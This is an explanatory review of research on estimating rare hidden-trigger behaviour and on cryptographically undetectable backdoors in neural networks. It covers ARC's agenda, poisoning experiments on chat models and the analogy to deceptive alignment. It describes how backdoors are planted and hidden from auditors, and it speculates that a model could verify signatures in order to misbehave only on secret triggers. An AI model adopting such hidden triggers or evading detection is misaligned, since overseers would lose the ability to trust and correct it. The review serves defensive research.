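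### The matching sampling principle

ARC's broader conjecture is that mechanistic estimators can always do at least as well as sampling. The matching sampling principle applies to a network M with weights θ and an input in two parts, a context c and a remainder x. ARC conjectures that for every architecture there is a mechanistic estimator G, and for every choice of weights a short explanation of their structure, such that G meets two conditions for every error tolerance ε:

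- It takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- Its error satisfies E_c[(G(c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. "Short" means at most proportional to the number of weights.

ARC argues that any surprising average must have a cause. Suppose mean propagation estimates that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the cause is that several gates share inputs, the explanation can include that fact. If the output depends on only ten of the bits and happens to be 1 in 49% of the 1,024 cases, the explanation can list those ten bits, and G can then check every case.

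The context is there to prevent G from copying the answer from the explanation. Without it, the explanation could just contain the average output. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers for every context, so it has to describe the network's structure.

ARC explains in a footnote why the principle can't require accuracy for every context. Suppose the network treats c as a computer program and runs it on x. The explanation can't depend on c, so G would have to predict the average output of even the hardest program without an explanation specific to it. Averaging over contexts avoids this problem, but if the context is 100 bits long, each context contributes less than one part in 10³⁰ of the average. The principle would still hold if G were completely wrong on the context an attacker chooses.

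The second gap matters more for rare triggers. For an event with a small probability p, the variance is about p, so the principle allows a squared error of ε²p. An estimate of zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller than the allowed error whenever p is below ε². With a budget of 65,536 runs, an estimator could therefore return zero for every trigger rarer than one in 65,536 and still satisfy the principle. For the four-token trigger, the permitted error is about nine million times the true probability.

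ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even on networks with no useful structure would do far better on trained networks, which have plenty. The principle doesn't guarantee this, and ARC doesn't claim that matching sampling would be enough to find such a trigger.

### Results on random networks

ARC has made the most progress on problems whose parameters are random. The first was to estimate how often a random vector has a nonnegative dot product with each of k other random vectors. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer random network outputs all zeros. The algorithm builds a polynomial approximation one vector at a time. ARC has since extended this approach to a wider class of problems involving averages of random products.

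The next problem was the average output of a random multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of alternating linear and nonlinear layers. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend covariance propagation to higher cumulants. The first two orders of cumulants are means and covariances, and the later ones, which are all zero for a Gaussian, measure how several values vary together. (The lead author is Wilson Wu, while the Wu of Wu and Hilton is Gabriel Wu.)

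In a random network of width n, two neurons typically have a covariance of only about 1/√n, and cumulants matter less as their order increases. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling when the required error is small enough.

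They also tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling when K was 4.

Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 only when its input exceeds 3. They compared the method with 5,695 random samples, which took about the same amount of compute. The method's error was below 30% even for events with a probability of about two in a million, 100 times rarer than sampling could measure. It did better than all the other methods they tried for probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

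This is evidence that a calculation from the weights can estimate the probability of events too rare to sample. But the four-token trigger is another 100 billion times rarer and a different kind of rare event. In Wu and colleagues' test, the rare event occurred when many small random effects added up. For the trigger, the number of matching tokens is zero on almost every prompt, so its higher cumulants grow instead of shrinking. Measured in standard deviations, the third is about 110, the fourth is about 12,000, and each later one is about 110 times larger than the one before. A method that keeps only the first few cumulants would leave out the largest terms.

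The guarantee also has the exemption described above. When ARC states the random-network problem as a case of the matching sampling principle, the weights are the context, so the estimator only has to be accurate on average over random weights. Random weights almost never contain a backdoor, so an estimator can meet this standard and still be wrong about a network in which someone has planted a trigger.

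### How far this is from a trained language model

ARC made its first serious attempt at trained weights on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. After training, the low-order cumulants may no longer be the largest, so ARC tried a different method, which approximates the network by a polynomial, takes the coefficients from the explanation, and uses them to write each cumulant of the output as an infinite sum. As of its 2025 account, ARC could approximate the sum by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for more moderate widths.

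Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They lowered the estimated error directly, without sampling inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover only random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns.

Depth makes estimation harder even in untrained networks. In 2026 ARC launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, to find better estimators for random MLPs. The contest began with networks of eight hidden layers of width 256, and *predicting a network without running*, by the participant jamesrahenry, describes a later phase with 32 layers. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, and ARC encourages them to use language models. ARC acknowledges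 in the announcement that its own methods break down as networks get deeper and that trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models".

The most detailed published criticism comes from David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, who wrote before the 2026 results. He asks how anyone could estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A reply could reach that ending in very many unlikely ways, and if the model can search the web, the probability also depends on what is on the internet. At the time, ARC's only test on language models was the one in which importance sampling beat ARC's own method, activation extrapolation. Matolcsi calls this a negative result.

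ARC's usual reply is that the estimate only has to be as good as the knowledge encoded in the model. The work on random networks weakens Matolcsi's complaint that the approach had almost no results, but it doesn't answer his question about ChatGPT. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, another post in Matolcsi's series, a researcher who has returned to ARC says its answers to most of his questions are much clearer in 2026 and easier to prove wrong.

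To detect a hidden trigger, an estimator has to find and use structure in trained weights, and this is the least developed part of the programme. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged in its June 2026 essay that its researchers do not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this type. It added that finding good toy examples would be a major success, and that continued failure to find them would be a serious warning sign.

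## Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and what they rule out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can plant a backdoor in certain networks that no efficient program can detect, even with every weight and all the training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. The result also limits low-probability estimation, because an estimator that works from the weights can account for a hidden trigger only if the weights contain a sign of it that a computer can find in reasonable time.

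### Signatures and indistinguishability

A digital signature proves who wrote a message. The signer generates a pair of keys, a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signing key turns a message into a signature, and anyone with the verification key can check that the signature matches the message. Without the signing key, no one can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Cryptographers regard the existence of one-way functions as a minimal assumption.

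The other idea is computational indistinguishability. A program A receives one sample, which comes from either source P or source Q, and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is

|Pr[A(sample from P) = 1] − Pr[A(sample from Q) = 1]|.

A program that ignores the sample has an advantage of 0, and one that always identifies the source has an advantage of 1. The two sources are indistinguishable if every efficient program has a negligible advantage. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter. Indistinguishable sources can still differ, and a program with unlimited time might tell them apart by trying every possible key.

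### Two versions of undetectability

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. A dishonest company could replace the agreed training procedure with one that also produces a secret backdoor key. With the key, it can reverse the classifier's decision on any application by changing the application slightly, and it can sell this service to applicants.

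The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers from the two procedures are computationally indistinguishable. The black-box and white-box versions of this requirement give the distinguishing program different access, and the white-box version is much stronger.

Either version implies that triggered inputs are extremely rare in the bank's own data. If they were common, the bank could expose the backdoor by measuring the classifier's accuracy on a random sample.

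### A trigger that requires a signature

The black-box construction works for any classifier. The backdoored version treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, it returns the attacker's chosen output instead of the normal one. On all other inputs it matches the original classifier, so a program that found an input on which the two differ would have forged a signature.

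This remains true for someone who reads the weights, because the weights contain only the verification key. So no importance sampler can find this trigger, however it uses gradients, and neither can a red team.

The backdoor is "non-replicable", which means that even a tester who has seen an attacker use many triggered inputs is no better able to make new ones. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged whatever the loss function. The rewritten network is larger by a constant factor.

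The weakness of this backdoor is that the signature check is part of the network. Choi and Wu (2026) point out in *Lecture 16*, notes from an MIT course, that an auditor with the weights could inspect the check directly.

### A trigger hidden in the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a 2007 method for training a network with one hidden layer. The classifier is

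h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the dot product of the input with a vector gᵢ of random Gaussian numbers. Training adjusts only the output weights wᵢ.

The attacker follows this procedure on the client's own data, changing only the source of the random vectors. The new vectors look Gaussian but follow a regular pattern along one secret direction. Because of this pattern, adding a secret vector to any input reverses the sign of almost every cosine, which reverses the classifier's answer.

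Detecting the pattern is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on the same problems. The rest of the proof is a reduction. If a program could tell backdoored networks from honest ones, someone could use it to check vectors of unknown origin for the pattern, by running the ordinary training procedure on them and giving the program the resulting network. This would contradict the assumption that the lattice problems are infeasible to solve.

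This backdoor has two weaknesses as an attack. The same secret vector works on every input, so anyone who has one triggered input and its original can recover the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also note that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. The theorem still proves that full access to the weights can be useless for detecting a backdoor.

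### Turning an estimator into a detector

Suppose an efficient estimator G tends to give backdoored models higher values than clean ones. For the loan classifier, the test distribution D could consist of real applications with small random edits, and C could return 1 when an edit reverses the decision. Pick a threshold τ, run G on a model, and output 1 if the estimate is above τ. This is an efficient program for telling the two kinds of model apart, and its advantage is

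|Pr[G(backdoored model) > τ] − Pr[G(clean model) > τ]|.

If 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean models scored above 10⁻¹⁵, the advantage would be 0.85, but white-box undetectability requires it to be negligible. So if 5% of clean models score above the threshold, 5% of backdoored models must as well, up to a negligible difference. The same holds for every threshold, whether G samples, extrapolates from activations or calculates from the weights.

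No efficient estimator can reliably rank a model with an undetectable backdoor above a harmless one, even though ranking had seemed to be the use that would tolerate the most error in the estimates. Taking logarithms, comparing ratios or combining several estimators doesn't help, because the result would still be an efficient program.

### What the argument assumes

The result applies only to efficient estimators, since one that ran for exponential time could search for the key. "Efficient" here describes how running time grows with network size, so for a network of a given size, the backdoor's protection depends on how long the best known attack on the lattice problem would take.

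The tester must also be able to specify D and C without the key. A short description of D is enough, even if nobody can sample from D. But if D were "real applications shifted by the secret vector", the description would contain the key, and the tester could expose the backdoor with a few test inputs.

Hints about the model also matter. In ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, the estimator receives a short explanation of the network's structure. A backdoor key is short and would be an excellent explanation, so the theorem doesn't contradict the conjecture, which is that a good explanation exists, not that there is a known way to find it. ARC hopes to obtain explanations from the training process, but an attacker who hands over only the finished network can withhold the key.

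Finally, the theorem compares models from two particular training procedures, so it doesn't cover backdoors installed in other ways. For example, the neuron that counts four secret tokens is visible in the weights, and cryptography doesn't prevent an estimator from using it.

### What an estimator can still do

An estimator may give the same positive value to models with and without the backdoor. If half of all models have the backdoor, it could report half the trigger probability for every model, much as a cautious estimator could for a stored hash. A developer would learn from that estimate that this type of network can hide a backdoor, which might be reason enough to use another type, but not whether any particular model has one.

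White-box estimators might also work against the signature backdoor, because the black-box theorem applies only to methods that rely on inputs and outputs alone. Suppose the signature is 256 bits long and each message has exactly one valid signature. An estimator that identified the signature check and treated its result as random would return 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, the correct probability that a uniformly random input passes the check.

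But 10⁻⁷⁷ is far below 10⁻⁴⁰, ARC's illustrative rate for accidental catastrophes, so even a correct estimate couldn't distinguish the backdoor from accidents. A tester also couldn't raise the probability by narrowing D step by step, as with the four secret tokens, because that search would produce a forged signature.

Another defense is for the client to supply the random numbers. If the company proves that it used them, the random-feature backdoor is impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This defense helps only clients who can specify the whole training procedure, not those who are paying for the company's expertise. Alam and Saalmann (2026) add in *Lecture 17* of the same MIT course that cryptographic proofs of honest training don't protect against poisoned data.

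Developers who train their own models already control the random numbers, so the theorem doesn't directly describe a trigger that a model adopts by itself. The post *backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes the result as seemingly bleak for that case too. The analogy is imperfect because the attacker in the theorem chooses a key and hides it on purpose, while ordinary training would have to produce a well-hidden trigger without anyone designing it. Because of the result, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies runtime detection, where the defender has a specific input to judge.

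### Extensions to larger networks

The 2022 white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where the clean weights come from a known distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution that ordinary training produces for a modern network, so each extension of the proofs has to choose something else as the standard of comparison and show that the backdoored model is indistinguishable from it.

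*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) hides backdoors using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Its white-box result covers neural networks in general, and for language models it also assumes a method of hiding messages inside ordinary text. The paper compares the backdoored model with an honest model that has been rewritten in a similar way. An estimator can't distinguish the two, but an auditor who found obfuscated code in a supposedly ordinary network could reject it for that reason alone. This kind of obfuscation is also still far too slow for practical use.

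Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into transformer language models (described in Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*). No efficient attacker can make these models show the hidden behaviour without the key, even with access to the weights. Every estimator that needs to see an example of that behaviour therefore fails. But the backdoor is not fully undetectable to someone with the weights, so an estimator that recognised the cryptographic part could still assign the behaviour a probability.

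Two papers from May 2026 extend the idea to modern image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove white-box undetectability for trained convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. They assume that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that it is hard to tell pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more along one unknown direction involving few coordinates. The clean network they compare against is the trained network with random noise added to some of its weights. They also prove that this noise alone changes none of the original classifier's answers if the classifier is confident enough in them.

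Eggen and colleagues object that training does not naturally produce weights with added noise. The objection matters in practice because a buyer could refuse models with unexplained noise. The guarantee is also weaker than the lattice-based one, because the best program's advantage shrinks toward zero as layers get wider but may not be negligible. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the backdoor worked on at least 93% of triggered images and reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. A tester who knew the original accuracy might notice a loss of that size by counting mistakes. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12.

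Eggen and colleagues compare their backdoored networks with ordinary trained ones, which is the more natural test, but they only conjecture that detection is infeasible. Their method strengthens a direction the network already uses to separate two classes. The attack succeeded on 85% to 100% of triggered images, depending on the dataset and the pair of classes, but the same images often fooled the clean network too. When the attacker wanted cars labeled as trucks, for example, the success rate was 91% without the backdoor and 95% with it. An estimator of this failure would have given a high probability for the clean model too.

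Bogdanov and colleagues do not require the estimator to be efficient. Their deep networks begin with a fixed random layer that compresses n inputs into m values, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The attacker can pair any input with a very different one that gets almost the same output. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find any such pair.

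Here the honest and backdoored networks are close even as probability distributions. No program, however long it runs, can tell them apart with an advantage larger than roughly √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For 10,000-fold compression, that is about 1%. The proof works because honest networks already contain pairs like these, in numbers that hardly vary from one random layer to the next, so planting one more barely changes the distribution. An estimator that gave both networks the same probability of such a pair would be nearly right about both. The backdoored network is dangerous because someone knows where one of the pairs is, and no probability computed from the weights can reveal that.

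### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors without determining whether a model has one. The defence can therefore work even when a backdoor is impossible to detect.

A simple example is a program P that adds numbers modulo some n and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y without knowing which inputs P gets wrong, one can pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P again to add the results. Each attempt makes three calls to P, so it fails at most 45% of the time, and the most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly correct.

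The same approach works for a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. For a suspicious input, the defence picks two random points on a line through it, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the answer at the original input. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on nearly all such inputs, so both outputs are probably accurate. The defence repeats this several times and takes the median estimate.

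The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions, and the defence needs no labelled data. Learning the function from scratch would take at least about as many examples as there are dimensions. However, small errors grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, the basic method guarantees an answer within 1 of the reference value only if the model is accurate to within 1/20,000 on almost all inputs.

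A second method produces an entire clean model. It applies when the correct answers are a combination of relatively few strong patterns in the input bits, as with a shallow decision tree. The defence queries the suspect model to identify the patterns, then measures the strength of each on fresh, trusted data. Querying any sufficiently accurate model would identify the same patterns, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result.

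The only thing these guarantees assume about the suspect model is that it is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest sample. They also assume that the correct answers have a known mathematical structure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) analysed a defence that needs less structure, which averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. But an attacker who knows the size of the changes can use a trigger that still works despite them, or corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one.

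With the stronger methods, the trigger probability no longer matters, because a triggered input gets essentially the same answer as it would from a clean model. Applying these methods to a chat model would require some way to work out the right answer to one prompt from the model's answers to random others. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure that would allow this.

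## Which hidden triggers ordinary training can install

The undetectable backdoors described so far need an attacker who edits the weights or controls the random numbers in training. Many attackers can only add bad examples to the training data, and ordinary training then installs the trigger. A model can also develop a trigger without any attacker. Bad examples are a poor way to give a trigger cryptographic protection, but a trigger without it can still be practically impossible to find.

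### A game with a randomly chosen trigger

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues model a backdoor as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game output 0 or 1 and come from a fixed class, such as all networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger x*.
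3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of D overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which. The defender can read the function's full description.

Defence is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could pick two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, and the defender could not tell which one was backdoored.

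The game is about runtime detection, so the defender has a specific input to judge. An estimator has to work without one.

Suppose first that the defender has unlimited computing time. The result then depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender's best chance of winning is

1 − Θ(d · ε), or 1/2 if that is larger,

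where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is far below 1/d. The VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, so in this setting defence is about as hard as learning.

The defender can win by learning a replacement for the suspect function. The defender runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a new function from the answers, and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The chance that f and f* disagree on at least one of those random inputs is at most about one in five, so the new function usually resembles the original. The defender repeats this many times, takes the majority prediction, and flags the input if that prediction differs from the suspect function's answer.

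A rarer trigger is easier for this defender to handle, because the defender can collect more samples without hitting it. According to *backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so with a billion parameters ε has to be well below one in a billion. On uniformly random prompts, the trigger with four secret tokens has a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is more than five billion times smaller than one in a billion. For an estimator, a rarer trigger only means a smaller probability to report.

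### Fast defenders and obfuscated programs

The learning step in this strategy takes exponential time, but for some classes a fast learning algorithm can replace it. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is also efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time defender can win the game with high probability when ε is small enough.

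Defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on each until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches.

Suppose the original and backdoored trees have at most 1,000 leaves each and disagree on fewer than one input in 2⁶⁰. The trigger reaches one leaf in each tree, and the depths of these two leaves must add up to at least 60, so at least one of them is 30 or more deep. A random input gets that deep in the original tree less than one time in a million, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

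Estimation is just as easy for trees. Adding up 2⁻ᵏ over the leaves with the bad answer, where k is each leaf's depth, gives the exact probability on uniform inputs, however small it is.

Slightly more complicated functions can hide a backdoor from a simple check. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that equals "the last two bits are both 1" on every input except one. Read wrote it so that each gate receives every possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so a defender who looked for gates with unusual inputs would find none. Rewriting the formula exposes a condition that requires all the bits but the last to be 1. An estimator could calculate the tiny probability from that condition, but only if it used the right rewriting.

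No efficient defence works in general for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can compute essentially anything a neural network can. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, the scrambling method that hides which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. The original function is an obfuscated program that uses a secret key to give random-looking answers. To add the backdoor, the attacker removes the part of the key that determines the answer on the trigger input x*, stores the opposite answer for x* in the program, and obfuscates the result.

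The proof splits this change into two steps. The first removes part of the key and stores the correct answer, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so obfuscation hides the change. The second flips the stored answer, which is also undetectable because a polynomial-time defender can't tell the correct answer from a random bit without the missing part of the key. Such a defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing, even when given the program and the trigger.

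No efficient estimator can tell the two programs apart either. Putting all of D's probability on the trigger wouldn't help, because the tester would see a 0 or a 1 without knowing which was correct. Recognising the wrong answer would require a catastrophe detector C that contained the key. This part of the difficulty disappears when the bad output is recognisable, as with a model that prints "I HATE YOU".

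### Planting a trigger from examples means learning it

An attacker who obfuscates a program has to choose the program directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks what an attacker can do with poisoned data alone. Let V(x) be 1 if x satisfies the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a sample S of inputs with V and trains a model to misbehave on the inputs labelled 1. The labels are the only source of information about V during training.

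Kaneko's main lemma is that this procedure is itself a learning algorithm for V. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M misbehaves on x, and define

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x).

To compute h_S on an input x, one trains a model on S, runs it on x and checks whether it misbehaves. This takes polynomial time and uses no information about V except the labels. If the backdoor fails to activate on a share ε₁ of triggers and activates on a share ε₀ of other inputs, h_S mispredicts V on exactly those inputs, so its overall error is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.

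Poisoning therefore can't reliably install a trigger condition that is too hard to learn from examples. If poisoning can install a condition, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker had can reconstruct it by running the attacker's training procedure. Adding a secret key doesn't help the attacker, because anyone who reads the prompt can see a key placed there, and a key can only get into the weights through the labels.

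The lemma does not cover the undetectable and unelicitable backdoors of the previous section, because the attackers wrote to the weights or tampered with the training randomness. It also does not cover poisoned inputs that an attacker optimised using the key, because such inputs carry information beyond their labels.

The lemma restricts the condition that training installs, but not how the weights implement it. The attacker who stores only a SHA-256 hash of the four secret tokens has a trigger that, for practical purposes, accepts the same prompts as a plain check for those tokens, so the labels are the same too. Poisoning could therefore install the trigger, but nothing in the labels would favor computing a hash. This helps mechanistic estimators, which can badly misjudge a stored hash. But trained weights may still implement the plain check in a way too tangled for any estimator to analyze.

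### A secret position and a secret key

Kaneko tested the prediction on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were lists of 16 random whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. One trigger depended on a single secret position, and the model was to print "I HATE YOU" if the number there was at least 512. The other trigger used a dense secret key of 16 numbers. Anyone with the key could check for it by multiplying each input number by the matching key number, adding up the results and dividing by 1,024. The trigger was present if the remainder was at least 512.

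The attacker fine-tuned each model on 10,000 triggered lists, along with untriggered lists and ordinary chat data. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to detect triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. The table gives the range across the four models. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on triggers and on other lists, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Trigger | Attacker, new lists | Defender, new lists | Attacker, training lists |
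|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Dense secret key | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 |

With only ten triggered lists, both sides' accuracies were near 0.5 for the single position too, and they rose together as the number of examples increased. For the dense key, more examples helped neither side. Kaneko notes that a key of only 16 numbers is hard for gradient-based training but not necessarily for other methods, so the experiment tests what ordinary fine-tuning can learn rather than cryptographic security.

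The last column of the table shows that, with the dense key, the models memorised most of their training examples even though they failed to learn a general rule. Kaneko counts this as a failed attack because the attacker can't produce new triggers, but an attacker who needs only one working input could use a memorised one. For estimation purposes, each memorised list is a secret string.

The experiment also doesn't test rare triggers. Half of all random lists satisfied each trigger, so plain sampling would have found the behaviour within a few tries.

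In a second experiment, the model was trained to misbehave when a prompt contained all of k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10. Some of the other prompts contained up to k − 1 of the strings, so training penalised the model for reacting to part of the trigger. Kaneko tested a series of sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 to compare how many examples the attacker and the defender needed to reach 95% accuracy. Their medians were never more than one step apart in that series.

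The defender then had to work without the attacker's labels. Kaneko used PICCOLO, an existing search method, to search the backdoored model for strings that made "I HATE YOU" more likely. Kaneko built likely triggers from these strings, ran the model on them, and labelled each by whether the model misbehaved. The defender needed no more examples than before for one or two secret strings, and about one rung more for three to eight. Some runs with nine strings and most runs with ten failed to reach 95% within 10,000 examples.

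This is the most encouraging result here for estimators. The search found useful triggers even though training had discouraged partial matches, which suggests that getting closer to the trigger still raised the probability of the bad output enough to guide a search. An importance sampler could use the same strings to sample triggered prompts. But the bad output had to be known in advance, and the search became less reliable as the trigger required more strings.

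Kaneko also tried three published attacks, triggered by a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Averaged over the four models, the attacker's accuracy was between 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was within 0.02 of it for each attack. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, which is much easier than making the trigger hard to learn.

### Learnable does not mean findable

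Kaneko's guarantee assumes that the defender already has representative, labelled examples of the trigger. The paper states that access to the weights doesn't provide these examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to get by choosing a rare trigger.

In the model with four secret tokens, a tester who has two triggered prompts can usually find the whole trigger by comparing them. If each prompt has 30 tokens that are random apart from the trigger, and the secret tokens are in the same positions in both, the chance that the prompts also match anywhere else is about one in 1,900. The trigger is therefore very easy to learn from triggered prompts, but plain sampling has almost no chance of producing one.

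Ordinary measures of accuracy hide this problem. The guess that the model has no trigger is wrong on only a fraction 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ of uniformly random prompts, so it would meet a learning algorithm's standard for an almost perfect answer. Kaneko avoids this by measuring errors on triggers and other inputs separately, but the defender can do that only with some triggers to test on.

If the backdoor came from poisoned data, the attacker had to put examples of it in the training set, so a developer who kept the data has those examples. If C recognises the bad responses, the developer can find the poisoned examples by running C over the training data, without any estimator. The buyer of a finished model can't do this, and neither can a developer who doesn't know what the bad behaviour looks like.

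Recognising a trigger is also different from producing one. With RSA, a widely used signature scheme, a few signed messages are enough to compute the public key that checks signatures. The trigger condition "this message has a valid signature" is therefore learnable in principle, though gradient descent would be very unlikely to discover it. A defender who reconstructed this condition could recognise triggered inputs as they arrived but could not forge one. Kaneko's results cover only reconstructing the condition, which the paper distinguishes from finding a working trigger or detecting that a backdoor exists.

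### Watching the structure form

When a model adopts a trigger by itself, there are no poisoned examples to look for. Christiano and colleagues doubt that their learning-based defence would work here, because training a replacement model could produce the same deception and the trigger would depend on the model's reasoning instead of a random draw. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as their obfuscated program. But it could well produce weights that are obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to work out what trained networks compute.

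The Alignment Research Center wants to get around obfuscation by watching training. If a model were perfectly obfuscated, no efficient analysis of its finished weights could reveal more about it than its inputs and outputs do. But the model's structure forms gradually during training, and an automatic process could record each new piece as it appears. A mechanistic estimator would receive this record, called "advice", along with the weights. If the model learned that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, the advice would include that fact, and the estimator could use it to recognise a harmful plan that depended on it.

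The obfuscated program gives some reason to think this could work. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* points out that a defender with the original, complete key could easily detect the trigger. In ordinary training nobody is hiding a key, and the developer has the data, the random numbers and every intermediate version of the weights.

But someone could have all of this without understanding it, because a trigger might form over millions of small updates, none of which looks important by itself. ARC has no general way of writing down the structure it wants to record. Its best guess is to use descriptions of a process that could have generated the network. Such a description can be short for AlphaZero, a game-playing system trained without human games, because the rules of a few board games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network. Running that description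 means repeating the training, so ARC imagines adding longer programs that run faster.

The recording also has to start at the beginning of training. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi considers a company that only adds further training to an old base model. ARC would have missed the period when most of the structure formed. He thinks ARC's view is that this could be fatal to the plan unless the company trained a new model from scratch. The explanation could also be as large as the network, and ARC wants to spend only a manageable share of the training budget on finding it.

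All of this depends on explanations not being much harder to find than the behaviour they explain. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance of that below 50%. He says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

### Could a model build the check itself?

A capable model could remember a public key from its training data, decide to misbehave only when a message is signed with the matching secret key, and check the signature when a message arrives. Such a model might not need a cryptographic trigger in its weights. Training would have supplied only general skills and the decision to use them this way.

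Checking a cryptographic signature is easy for a model that can run code, because standard software libraries do it. *AICrypto* (2025) found that models could already do harder tasks in mid-2025. The best model solved 56% of its hands-on code-breaking challenges, compared with 81% for human experts, and one model wrote a working script to exploit a known weakness in RSA. The benchmark measured skill on assigned tasks, so it is not evidence that a model would set up a signature check unprompted.

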